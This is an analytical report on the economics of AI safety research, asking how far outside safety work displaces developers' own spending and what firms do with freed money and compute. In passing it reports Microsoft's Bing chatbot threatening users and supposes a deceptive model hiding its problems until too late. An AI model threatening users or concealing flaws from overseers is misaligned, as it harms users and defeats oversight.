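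By this argument, a charity that funds theory adds to the total amount of safety research, while one that funds fixes for current models mostly saves companies money. The paper counts offer some support for this, since 31 of the 80 papers were on human feedback and 2 were on safety by design, which includes much of the theory.

Whether a company can expect to benefit soon matters more than whether the research is theoretical or experimental. Companies usually can't expect early benefits from theory, but the same is true of some experiments. Research on model organisms, for example, is entirely experimental and had only one paper. Some work on human feedback, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, is still speculative, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods with quicker and surer returns.

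Work that nobody else would do isn't necessarily worth doing. It may be irrelevant to the systems people build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading centre for theory about agents, moved away from such theory because it doubted that the work would produce significant results in time. A theoretical result that does matter might also make a dangerous system seem safe enough to sell. When displacement is low, the researcher is responsible for more of the work's effect, including any harm.

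### Sooner and differently

Saying that safety research would have been done anyway can mean that it would have happened a week later or ten years later. People in the field argued about this at length over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his own work on it. He argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought it would also become more certain that somebody would have developed it anyway.

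A commenter replied that this defence left him with nothing to be proud of, because his work either made no difference, if others would have developed RLHF without him, or did harm by making AI more capable.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has its effect this way. He said that by the commenter's reasoning, the people who scaled up language models had no effect on AI progress either, since somebody else would have done it. And if nobody else would have developed RLHF, its effect on capabilities was a downside to weigh against its benefits, which might still be larger.

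Safety research that a company would eventually have done itself can still add value by arriving sooner. Suppose a developer would build a safety tool next year for $2 million, and a nonprofit publishes an equally good one today. The developer's customers get an extra year of protection, and the developer saves $2 million. If the developer releases a model during that year that could do serious damage, the benefit of the protection may far outweigh any harm from how the developer spends the savings. If the tool is useful only for systems that are three years away, the extra year may be worth nothing, though other researchers could use the time to improve the tool.

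Timing affects the harms too. If RLHF arrived sooner because of safety researchers, better chatbots probably did as well. Much of the discussion was about the size of this effect. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra research investment would have, and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano thought a version of ChatGPT trained on examples of good conversations instead of RLHF would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter attributed the effect to ChatGPT's free and convenient chat page.

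The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in early 2023. He believed it failed commercially because it was trained without RLHF. This would be good evidence if he was right about the training, but he was relying on another person's guess.

The two sides were closer than they had seemed. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano said he would probably accept that, and guessed that such an increase might bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic still thought this money would do several times as much harm as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI.

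Christiano and the critic also disagreed about who else would have done the work. The critic said that Anthropic was the only other company at the frontier with its own RLHF system before ChatGPT came out. Christiano pointed out that a different team at OpenAI, under John Schulman, had built ChatGPT. The critic didn't accept Schulman as an independent replacement, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if warned that the method would speed up commercialisation. A claim that work would have been done anyway therefore needs a plausible replacement and date. It is strongest when several companies with ordinary commercial motives are already close to the same result.

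### The same job, done better

A displacement rate can miss differences in the quality of the work. A replacement who starts on the same day but cares less about catastrophe may do the job less well. Or suppose a developer cancels a $2 million monitor that would have caught 60% of an agent's dangerous actions and uses a nonprofit's monitor that catches 80%. The developer saves the full $2 million, but its users are still safer than they would have been.

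Publication restrictions also affect quality. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. If a company researcher and an equally skilled outside researcher studied the same flaw, only the outsider's results might reach other developers and regulators.

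This argument is easy to overuse, because nearly everyone who takes a safety job believes they care more than the person who would otherwise have had it, and caring about catastrophe doesn't make someone a good engineer. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* points out that judging whether career advice in this field does any good requires data on how often applicants succeed and how good the candidates are, neither of which is available. Without that data, a claim to do better work is most believable where commercial incentives clearly favor worse work, as with tests that a company wants its own model to pass.

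### How to measure it

None of these studies measured displacement among AI developers, and the drug and defence results don't show how companies divide money between safety and capabilities. Sorting research by commercial value shows where displacement is likely, but not how large it is, so any precise figure for safety research as a whole would be a guess. A rate above one half seems plausible for a finished tool that several developers were about to build. The rate is probably close to zero for treaty verification.

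Companies could provide better data. Each quarter, a developer could record its planned safety projects, with their budgets, staff and computing power, and note which ones it later cancelled or shrank because someone else had published a usable result. It would also have to record where the people and money went. An auditor could collect these records from several developers and publish only the totals. Staff might give self-serving answers about why a project ended, so developers would have to file their plans before the outside work was published.

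Another method would compare developers that can use a piece of outside work with developers that can't, perhaps because it only fits certain kinds of model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free tool is worth $2 million to each developer that can use it. Over the next year, those developers each cut their spending on the problem it addresses from $10 million to $9 million, while the others each raise theirs from $10 million to $10.5 million. Without the tool, the first group would presumably have raised their spending to about $10.5 million too. The tool therefore reduced each developer's spending by about $1.5 million, and dividing that by the tool's $2 million value gives a displacement rate of 0.75.

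That comparison fails if the two groups would have diverged anyway. Researchers could instead use the method that Moretti and colleagues used for defence and look for changes in outside funding that have nothing to do with AI. If a foundation's investments did well and it raised all its grants by a third, the topics it already funded most would get the most extra money, and researchers could check whether developers then cut their own spending on those topics. The investments couldn't be in AI companies, because a boom in AI would raise developers' budgets too.

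Published papers could help identify the topics where outside research displaces company work. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, assembled 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Researchers could use a collection like this to see whether companies publish less on a topic after universities publish more. They would also need to know how many people and how much computing power the companies were devoting to the topic, since a company may stop publishing because the work has become too valuable to share.

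## What companies do with the money they save

A developer that saves $2 million because a nonprofit has published a safety tool won't necessarily build stronger models sooner. In the one-budget model, every dollar the developer took out of safety went into capabilities, but only because its budget was fixed and had just those two uses. A company that can raise more money whenever it has a good use for it won't necessarily spend the savings on capabilities.

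Suppose investors will lend a developer as much as it wants at 10% a year. The developer then spends on capabilities until the next dollar would bring back only $1.10 a year later. Saving $2 million on safety changes neither the interest rate nor the returns on capabilities, so the most profitable capabilities budget stays the same. The developer borrows $2 million less or pays its shareholders $2 million more.

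The developer's models don't become safer either, because the developer, like Tsoy's travel agencies, cuts its own safety spending by the full value of whatever it gets for free. Whoever paid for the tool has in effect donated to the developer's investors, which wastes charitable money but doesn't speed up a race.

In practice, investors usually want a higher return the more a company asks them for. Suppose the cost of money rises by c for each further dollar the developer raises, and the return on capabilities falls by f for each further dollar it spends on them. The developer saves a dollar, puts a share m of it into capabilities and raises 1 − m less from investors. The cost of money then falls by c × (1 − m) and the return on capabilities falls by f × m. The two balance when

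m = c / (c + f)

If the company can raise any amount of money at the same cost, c is zero and so is m, meaning none of the saving goes into capabilities. If it can't raise another dollar at any price, m is 1 and all of the saving does. For a case in between, suppose raising another $1 billion adds 0.1 percentage points to the cost of money, while spending another $1 billion on capabilities lowers the return on that spending by 0.3 points. Then m is 0.25, so a quarter of the saving goes into capabilities.

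This reasoning covers only savings that don't depend on how much the company builds. Suppose customers insist that a developer buy $5 of monitoring for every $100 it spends running coding agents. If a nonprofit makes the monitoring free, each agent becomes cheaper to run, and the developer will run more of them even if it can borrow without limit.

### Plenty of money, not enough chips

Anthropic, which filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026, isn't short of money. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that the company was also borrowing, including $63 billion in a single week, and that the listing could bring in another $100 billion.

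Anthropic is short of computing power. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, called finding enough of it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". The company's IPO filing describes customer demand as exceeding the available supply, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that the company links its present capacity to purchases made 12 to 18 months earlier. When it runs short, it can buy extra compute at short notice, typically at a higher price per unit. An extra $2 million in cash therefore buys Anthropic little that it couldn't already afford. Even if it does buy more chips, another developer may otherwise have used them, in which case the race as a whole goes no faster.

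When an outside result frees compute, Anthropic can put that compute to other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the filing as calling the company's compute "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Tom's Hardware quotes similar wording, "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic also owes about 80% of its computing commitments whether or not customers use the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

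Suppose a safety team at Anthropic plans to run 1,000 chips for a month to generate attacks on a new model, and a university publishes an equally good set of attacks first. Anthropic has already committed to paying for the chips, so no money goes back to investors, and the next team in the queue uses the chips instead. By contrast, a theorem that saves the company two salaries frees no chips. When a developer has already committed to paying for its chips, a funder should ask how much compute an outside project would free, as well as how much money it would save.

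The filing gives a rough idea of where freed compute would go. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of that served paying customers and at most 7% served free users, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic divided freed compute in the same way, m would be around 0.6, because that 66% includes some safety research. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split, and it may not divide additional compute the same way. With customers waiting, it might well use freed chips to serve them first.

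Serving customers can still help a developer race, but more slowly. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in those six months and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve its paying customers. That revenue helps justify buying more chips, though the effect is probably weak for a company with $131 billion on hand.

This could change within a few years. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If demand is lower than expected, chips will sit idle and cash will run short. Freeing up compute would then be worth little, while freeing up cash could matter a great deal.

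Staff are scarce too, but they are harder to reassign than chips. A researcher who joined to work on deception may refuse to build a faster coding agent, or may do it badly. If she moves to another safety problem instead, the company still spends the saving on safety.

### How much companies spend on safety

The best recent figure for safety's share comes from Gan, who reports from Anthropic's own accounts that safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. If research gets two-thirds of all compute, safety gets about 4% of the total. At that rate, Anthropic's safety compute for the first half of 2026 would have cost roughly $360 million. The week may not have been typical, and the total depends on what the company counts as safety research, which Gan says is hard to tell apart from capability research.

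Gan's own calculations start from the assumption that 50% of the savings goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The 5% is close to what the Anthropic week implies. Estimates that Gan collects put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025, and at about 60% of Anthropic's in 2025. These estimates count some safety work as research.

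OpenAI once promised much more for safety. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It broke up the team responsible in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The pledge is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI spends now. It was also well below what some researchers wanted. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

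Companies' small safety budgets limit how much outside safety work can speed up AI development. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, $2 million would pay for about twenty minutes of compute. In Gan's scenario, moving one percentage point of compute into capability research shortens an 18-month stretch of AI development by 0.11 months. If outside work replaced all of the developer's safety research and all the freed compute went to capabilities, the stretch would be about half a month shorter.

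### The break-even

A small effect can still be a harmful one. Let v be the benefit to the world of one more dollar of safety work, and h the harm from one more dollar of capability spending. A dollar of usable outside work raises total safety work by 1 − d, where d is the displacement rate. It also frees d dollars, of which the developer spends a share m on capabilities. The outside dollar is therefore worth

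(1 − d) × v − d × m × h

This is positive when v is greater than h × d × m / (1 − d). In the basic example, d was 0.95 and all the savings went into capabilities (m = 1), so safety work has to do more than 19 times as much good per dollar as capability spending does harm. If only a fifth of the savings go into capabilities (m = 0.2), it has to do more than 3.8 times as much.

| Displacement rate (d) | All savings go to capabilities | Half do | A fifth do |
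|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.5 | 19.8 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.43 (the developer values doing its own work) | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Each figure is how many times h the value v must exceed for outside work to do more good than harm.*

The required ratio rises steeply as d gets close to 1. Raising d from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the ratio by five.

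The formula doesn't include the size of the developer's safety budget. The budget limits how many dollars outside work can displace, and therefore how large the total harm could be, but it doesn't by itself determine whether there is harm. With logarithmic returns, a small budget makes harm more likely because it brings d closer to 1.

For a funder, though, whether the outside dollar does net good or net harm may matter less than it seems, because replacing work that a developer would have done anyway wastes most of the money, whatever happens to the savings. Suppose v is 10 times h, d is 0.95 and m is 0.2. The outside dollar is then worth 0.5h − 0.19h, or 0.31h, which is about 3% of what it would be worth if it displaced nothing. Without the harm, it would still be worth only 5%.

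### How harmful is a capability dollar?

Nobody has measured v or h, but Gan's allocation model implies a ratio between them, which is useful if it isn't treated as an estimate.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one developer over the 18 months between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that outperforms the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance that humans lose control if the developer proceeds at full speed. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways to slow AI development. In Gan's model, danger rises with capability. Some of it builds up each month that a dangerous AI is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger AI. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down all later danger.

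Gan asks whether a regulator who wants more compute for safety should take it from customers or from capability research. Both options add the same amount of safety research, but only taking compute from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up. When the developer already spends about 15% of its compute on safety, taking the compute from capability research cuts the danger 25% more than taking it from customers. The slowdown accounts for all of that extra 25%, so the good done by a unit of safety research (v) is 4 times the harm done by a unit of capability research (h).

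The ratio is higher when safety gets a smaller share. Gan doesn't report it for the starting split, with 5% in safety, but solving the paper's equations for that split gives about 10. If the developer divides any extra compute in its existing proportions, outside work that would have used 1 unit of compute frees 0.95, of which 0.50 goes to capability research and 0.45 to customers. Break-even is then 0.50 / 0.05, or 10 times h, and the good and the harm almost exactly cancel. These assumptions are rough, so the net effect could easily be good or bad.

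The ratio depends heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, slowing down would slightly increase the danger, because people would spend more months exposed to dangerous models while learning little. In that case h is negative, and the speedup from moving compute from safety to capabilities does no harm.

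Timing also matters, because knowledge that arrives early protects against more of the later risk. In Gan's scenario, an extra safety programme that customers pay for at a constant rate lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A programme that costs customers the same, but starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety and then tapers off, lowers it to 51%. Outside work can therefore have a high v even if it only brings a result forward.

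Gan also counts the harm to customers when slower research delays better models. In Gan's calculation, when capability research takes more than 64% of compute, extra safety compute should come from that research, because each percentage point moved then causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. If the share is above 64%, a developer that moves compute from safety to capability research is doing the opposite of what Gan's calculation supports.

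### What race models add

Each formal model of AI races assumes a value of m, so these models don't show that a racing company would put every spare dollar into going faster.

Gan describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Resources have no other use in the model, so every dollar taken from safety goes to speed, and m is 1 by assumption.

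*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, developers can buy as much compute as they like at a constant price, and each divides its compute between safety and performance. The better a developer's performance, the more likely it is to win the race. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everybody bears a cost. A developer that received an extra $2 million would have no reason to buy more compute, however badly it wanted to win, because it was already buying all the compute that was worth the price.

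The best-known race model, from a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, does not include money. Each team has a level of skill and must give up speed to take more care. The team with the highest skill minus care builds the first advanced AI, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. Teams take less care when losing matters more to them and, surprisingly, when they know more about one another's skill. The model helps explain why developers might neglect safety, but not what they would do with the money they saved.

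Race models are more useful for explaining why h is probably positive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the same 18-month scenario. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, so each counts only part of the danger that its own speed adds. Finishing earlier also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. When the three race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the compute each puts into capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

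Most of the gap in risk comes from the contest for the prize. If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap closes. The contest accounts for less if he removes the shared danger first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These shares partly reflect the model's setup, in which Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into research and then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do it. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, or the stretch is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength fits this assumption.

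Freed compute would not speed up this race. Each developer chooses the share of compute for research that is best for it, and customers get what remains after safety and research. If outside work replaced some of a developer's safety research without changing the danger, its best research share would stay the same, and the freed compute would go to customers. In a race like this, speed depends on the prize, and a few million dollars make little difference. In Gan's model, each developer keeps one research share throughout, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance as a safety threshold rises.

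In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way. If a developer did speed up a little, its rivals might likewise speed up somewhat, which would make h larger than the direct effect of the first developer's spending. But Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the market divides the prize.

Jensen and colleagues' model does apply to free safety work that makes capabilities cheaper, such as the free monitor for coding agents, because such work is much like a fall in the price of compute. In their model, cheaper compute leads identical developers to buy more for both safety and performance. Whether this helps depends on how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute behind them, the odds against a disaster are 10 to 1, and developers double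 both kinds of compute. The odds fall to about 7 to 1 if doubling a system's performance cuts them to a quarter, but rise to about 12 to 1 if it cuts them by only 30%. A full account would also have to include how much safer the free monitor makes each agent.

### Savings for a careful developer

Many people who work on AI safety think the harm done by a dollar of capability spending depends on who spends it, whereas this report has so far treated it as the same for every company. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a common ranking in the field, with Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied behind it, and Meta and xAI further down. A careful developer can use a lead to take more time over safety, but if it falls behind, a careless one sets the pace. On this view, h for the careful developer is small or even negative.

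The opposing case requires less trust. A developer that puts 20% of each extra dollar into safety has a displacement rate of 0.8 instead of 0.95. Even if it spends all the savings on capabilities, v only has to be more than 4 times h.

Jensen and colleagues report results that support the argument for large subsidies to developers that differ greatly from their rivals. They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes the world safer than subsidising the rivals would, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the world less safe. As compute gets cheaper for one developer, safety can fall at first, because the developer is still racing and uses the compute to race harder. Safety rises towards certainty only when the subsidy is so large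 that the others can hardly compete.

Outside safety work saves a company too little to make its rivals stop competing. If outsiders replaced everything Anthropic does on safety, Anthropic would gain perhaps 4% more compute for other uses. Rivals can also use published tools, so these tools do little to help a careful developer pull ahead.

The evidence on whether Anthropic is careful is mixed. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, even though demand was growing. Mowshowitz reads the same filing less favorably. In his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Such a company could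 still be more careful than its competitors, but it would probably use any spare compute to compete with them.

Gan's finding that one developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all developers also weakens the case a little. But his model holds safety effort fixed, so it can't be used to test whether a developer with a comfortable lead would spend more on safety.

A more direct test is whether the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety grows when its total resources do. Anthropic's spending on compute almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If safety's share rose over that period, Anthropic plausibly spends some of the money it saves on safety. If the share fell, the company treats safety as a cost to keep down, whatever it says in its prospectus. Figures for two comparable months, a year apart, would be enough to start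 with.

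## Safety work that costs companies money

Some safety work leaves a developer with less money. A researcher who finds that a model lies to its users, for example, may force the company to spend months working out why. The developer's cash gain from a piece of safety work is

r − p − x

In what follows, r is the replacement cost, p is what the developer pays for the work, and x is any further cost the work imposes, such as extra compute or a late release. x excludes costs that a replacement's work would also have caused. In the invented cases below, r is $1.0 million.

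| Who does the work | r | p | x | Developer's cash gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee at market pay | $1.0m | $1.0m | 0 | 0 |
| Employee who accepts $0.7 million | $1.0m | $0.7m | 0 | $0.3m |
| Outside researcher | $1.0m | 0 | 0 | $1.0m |
| Employee at market pay whose findings lead to $0.5 million of extra testing | $1.0m | $1.0m | $0.5m | −$0.5m |

Any extra testing makes the first employee a net cost to the developer, but an outside researcher becomes one only if their findings cause more than $1.0 million of extra testing. If the employee paid $0.7 million made the discovery in the last row, she would cost the company $0.2 million overall, despite her pay cut.

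If the developer would never have bought the work, r is zero. For example, if an outsider exposes a flaw that nobody at the company planned to look for, and fixing it costs $0.5 million, the company is $0.5 million poorer.

Delaying a model's release can cost a company far more than salaries do. Anthropic took in about $630 million a week in the first half of 2026. If a new model would raise that by 5%, releasing it a week late would cost about $31 million in sales, before subtracting the cost of serving customers. That would cancel out what the company saves in a year if about 100 researchers each accept $300,000 less in pay.

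### Do safety researchers accept less pay?

Job advertisements allow a rough comparison of pay for safety work and for building more capable models. In January 2026, Anthropic offered base pay of $315,000 to $340,000 for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It offered $340,000 to $425,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, who would help build the next generation of models. The midpoint for the safety job was 14% lower. By March Anthropic had raised the range for the alignment job to $350,000 to $500,000, but in June it offered $350,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Engineer, Pretraining*.

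OpenAI's advertisements show a smaller gap, or none. Its *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* job and its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* job, a capabilities role, both offered $295,000 to $445,000. *Researcher, Alignment Science* offered $250,000 to $445,000, while *Researcher, Training*, another capabilities role, went up to $600,000. Both capabilities advertisements were still online in November 2026, but they describe models from 2024 and early 2025 as recent work, so their pay ranges may be out of date.

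Lower pay for safety jobs doesn't prove that safety researchers accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Anthropic asked for a master's degree or PhD in its January pre-training advertisement, but only a bachelor's degree in the alignment one. Engineering skill may affect pay more than whether a job concerns safety, since Anthropic offered up to $560,000 that month for a job building tools to study the inside of models. All these jobs also come with equity, which could easily outweigh the differences in salary.

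A better test is how much a developer pays to recruit people who haven't already committed to safety. In September 2026, OpenAI advertised a job as *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* that required no safety experience and offered $380,000 to $500,000. The minimum salary was $85,000 higher than for Pretraining Safety and $130,000 higher than for Alignment Science. Committed researchers' willingness to work for less could explain the gap, but OpenAI may also have valued agent safety more after the Hugging Face attack.

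A pay discount of around $100,000 a year is therefore plausible for some people, though nobody has shown that it exists. If 500 researchers at one developer each accepted $100,000 less, the developer would save $50 million a year. Anthropic spent about that much on compute each day in the first half of 2026.

### Is it good to cost a developer money?

Taking $0.5 million from a developer does good only if the money would otherwise have done harm. If the developer can replace it by raising another $0.5 million from investors, this leaves the investors poorer but does not slow the AI race.

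Wasteful spending passes this test as well as useful spending does. A consultant who charges $0.5 million for a safety report that nobody reads reduces capability spending as much as $0.5 million of testing would. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a dollar of safety work does 10 times as much good as a dollar of capability spending does harm, and that a fifth of the money would otherwise have gone to capabilities. A dollar of useful extra testing then does as much good as preventing $10.20 of capability spending, while a wasted dollar does as much as preventing 20 cents of it, so nearly all the benefit of useful spending comes from the testing itself.

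Wasting a developer's money can also do harm, because a poorer developer may cut its safety work. In the basic one-budget example, a developer that loses $1 million cuts its safety spending by $50,000 and capability spending by $950,000. Free safety work worth $1 million has exactly the opposite effect, so the waste does good only if the free work would do harm. That happens when a dollar of safety spending does less than 19 times as much good as a dollar of capability spending does harm. Anyone who accepts the example can't consistently think both that free replacements for company safety work are good and that costing the company money is good in itself.

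A developer that gives its safety team a fixed budget may take the whole cost of required work out of that budget. If the team has to spend $500,000 on a pointless report, it has that much less for finding out why a model lies.

Political advocacy can cost companies money too. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* recommends funding it, while accepting that companies would probably lobby harder in response. The post argues that even if this lobbying cancelled out everything the advocates achieved, the companies would still have spent money on it, and probably much more than the advocates did, because advocates have the truth on their side and the public distrusts technology companies.

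The cost to companies is a weak reason to fund advocacy. If advocates spent $1 million and Anthropic spent $5 million in response, that $5 million would equal what Anthropic spends on about two and a half hours of compute. The extra lobbyists might also help defeat other safety laws. The case for advocacy depends on whether it changes the law.

### Should safety researchers hold out for more?

According to a joke article with a serious point, written as a formal economic model, a developer can buy a reputation for safety for almost nothing. Suppose employing 100 respected safety researchers is worth $50 million to a developer because it makes the company more credible with governments and the public (the numbers are invented). To hire them, the developer would be willing to spend up to $500,000 per researcher on safety measures it wouldn't otherwise take. If the researchers bargained together,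 they could demand safety measures costing nearly that much.

Instead, each researcher compares what happens if she joins with what happens if she doesn't. The developer offers $1,000 of extra safety spending for each person who joins. Each researcher decides that $1,000 is better than nothing, so the developer gets all 100 for $100,000. The article adapts a similar argument about cryptocurrencies. If a buyer credibly promises to buy most of a currency's coins and wreck the currency, the coins will soon be worthless, so every holder should sell at any price above zero.

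The price in this model is extra safety spending, but the same reasoning can apply to salaries and push them down. A researcher who thinks she will do the job better than whoever would be hired instead has a reason to take it even at low pay, and the developer may know this and offer her less.

A commenter objected that the model has only one employer, while rival developers would have to bid against each other for researchers. Similarly, the only baker in town can charge each customer almost what the bread is worth to them, but several bakers have to compete on price. The article's author replied that even a single company and a single worker have to bargain, and that a larger supply of willing safety researchers lowers what each company has to offer, however many companies there are.

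Competition between AI developers probably raises alignment researchers' pay. The maximum pay Anthropic advertised for these researchers rose by $160,000 in about two months, which is consistent with this. But higher pay doesn't mean that a developer has agreed to take more safety measures, and OpenAI's disbanded safety team shows that researchers can join a company and still not get the compute they were promised.

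Another commenter argued that as many researchers as possible should join if the benefit to the world comes from their labour. If it comes mostly from what developers have to pay them, the commenter suggested, they should form something like a closed-shop union, in which nobody works for less than the agreed price.

On the figures used above, a researcher's labour matters more than what she costs the developer. Suppose she does $1.0 million worth of safety work a year, and her replacement would do it 10% less well. By staying, she adds $100,000 worth of safety work, which does as much good as preventing $1.0 million of capability spending. If she wins a $300,000 raise and a fifth of that would have gone to capabilities, she prevents only $60,000 of capability spending. If asking for the raise carries more than about a 6% chance of losing her job, the cost to the developer isn't a good enough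 reason to ask.

A better reason is that she can donate the raise. Ignoring tax, $300,000 donated to useful safety research that no developer would have paid for does as much good as preventing $3 million of capability spending. "Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium" advises highly paid safety workers to consider donating. Anthropic also offers to match some equity donations, which could make the gift larger.

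The bribe argument works only if each researcher considers only her own effect. Researchers who agreed on a minimum set of safety commitments, and refused to join any developer that wouldn't accept them, could get much more from developers. The article suggests that social pressure can work in a similar way, because someone whose friends disapprove of working at a developer will need a better offer to go there.

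### When only careful developers pay

A cost that slows all AI developers may do good, but a cost that slows only the careful ones could leave a careless developer in the lead. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this objection ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction). Without regulation, developers can ignore new safety measures, so only the careful ones adopt them and slow down. A lead then tends to grow, because the developer with the best models attracts more investment and can use those models to build better ones.

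The post compares three scenarios and predicts that strong safety research makes things worse if policy is weak. With strong research and weak policy, which the post describes as the present situation, careless developers leave careful ones far behind. With weak research and weak policy, careful developers run a few more checks than their rivals but stay close enough for a lucky breakthrough to put them ahead. With strong research and strong policy, every developer has to pass the checks, and fines force cheaters out of the race.

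More research is unlikely to hurt a careful developer that is free to choose, because the research gives it another option. If a measure would make it lose the lead, and it thinks that would be worse than going without the measure, it can turn the measure down. More research could still hurt it if its staff or past promises forced it to adopt a measure that wasn't worth the delay, or if it underestimated how much the delay would help its rivals.

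The direct delay may also be small. At the rate in Gan's model, moving five percentage points of compute out of capability research would delay a careful developer by a little over half a month over 18 months. That could decide a very close race, but it would grow into the huge gap the post describes only if investors or self-improving models amplified it.

The weakest premise, according to the post, is that careful developers make slower progress. Safety work uses compute, failed tests can mean retraining a model, and investors may prefer companies that spend more on capabilities. Careful developers may also turn down profitable contracts. The post's example is Anthropic, which had a dispute with the US Department of Defense and was designated a supply chain risk, which barred federal contractors from using its products.

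Anthropic is also the best evidence against this premise. It has a reputation as the most careful of the large developers, yet investors haven't shunned it. It may have succeeded despite its caution, or it may be less careful than its reputation suggests.

Careful developers might even be faster, since a careless one may suffer a failure that forces it to undo months of work. Businesses may also prefer a supplier that won't leak their data. The post raises both possibilities but argues that a deceptive model might hide the problem until it is too late, and that the kind of safety that businesses want may do little to prevent extinction. Cheaper tests could also reduce the cost of being careful.

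According to the displacement argument, safety research can backfire by saving developers money; according to this objection, it can backfire by costing them money. A free tool saves the most for developers that had planned to spend the most on that kind of safety, and these are often the careful ones. A costly new measure takes money from the developers that adopt it, and unless a law requires it, these are mostly the careful ones too. If careful developers do less harm with their money than others do, saving them money matters less than the displacement argument implies, and costing them money is less useful.

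### When the law makes everyone pay

A law can make careless developers pay as well. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires audits of developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring writes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the law in effect reaches every major frontier developer in the world, because it applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use.

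The extra cost falls mainly on developers that would have skipped the audit. For them r is zero, so they lose the auditor's fee and their own staff's time. A developer that would have hired an equally good auditor anyway loses nothing. If careful developers are the ones that would have paid for audits voluntarily, then the law mainly burdens the less careful ones, contrary to the objection.

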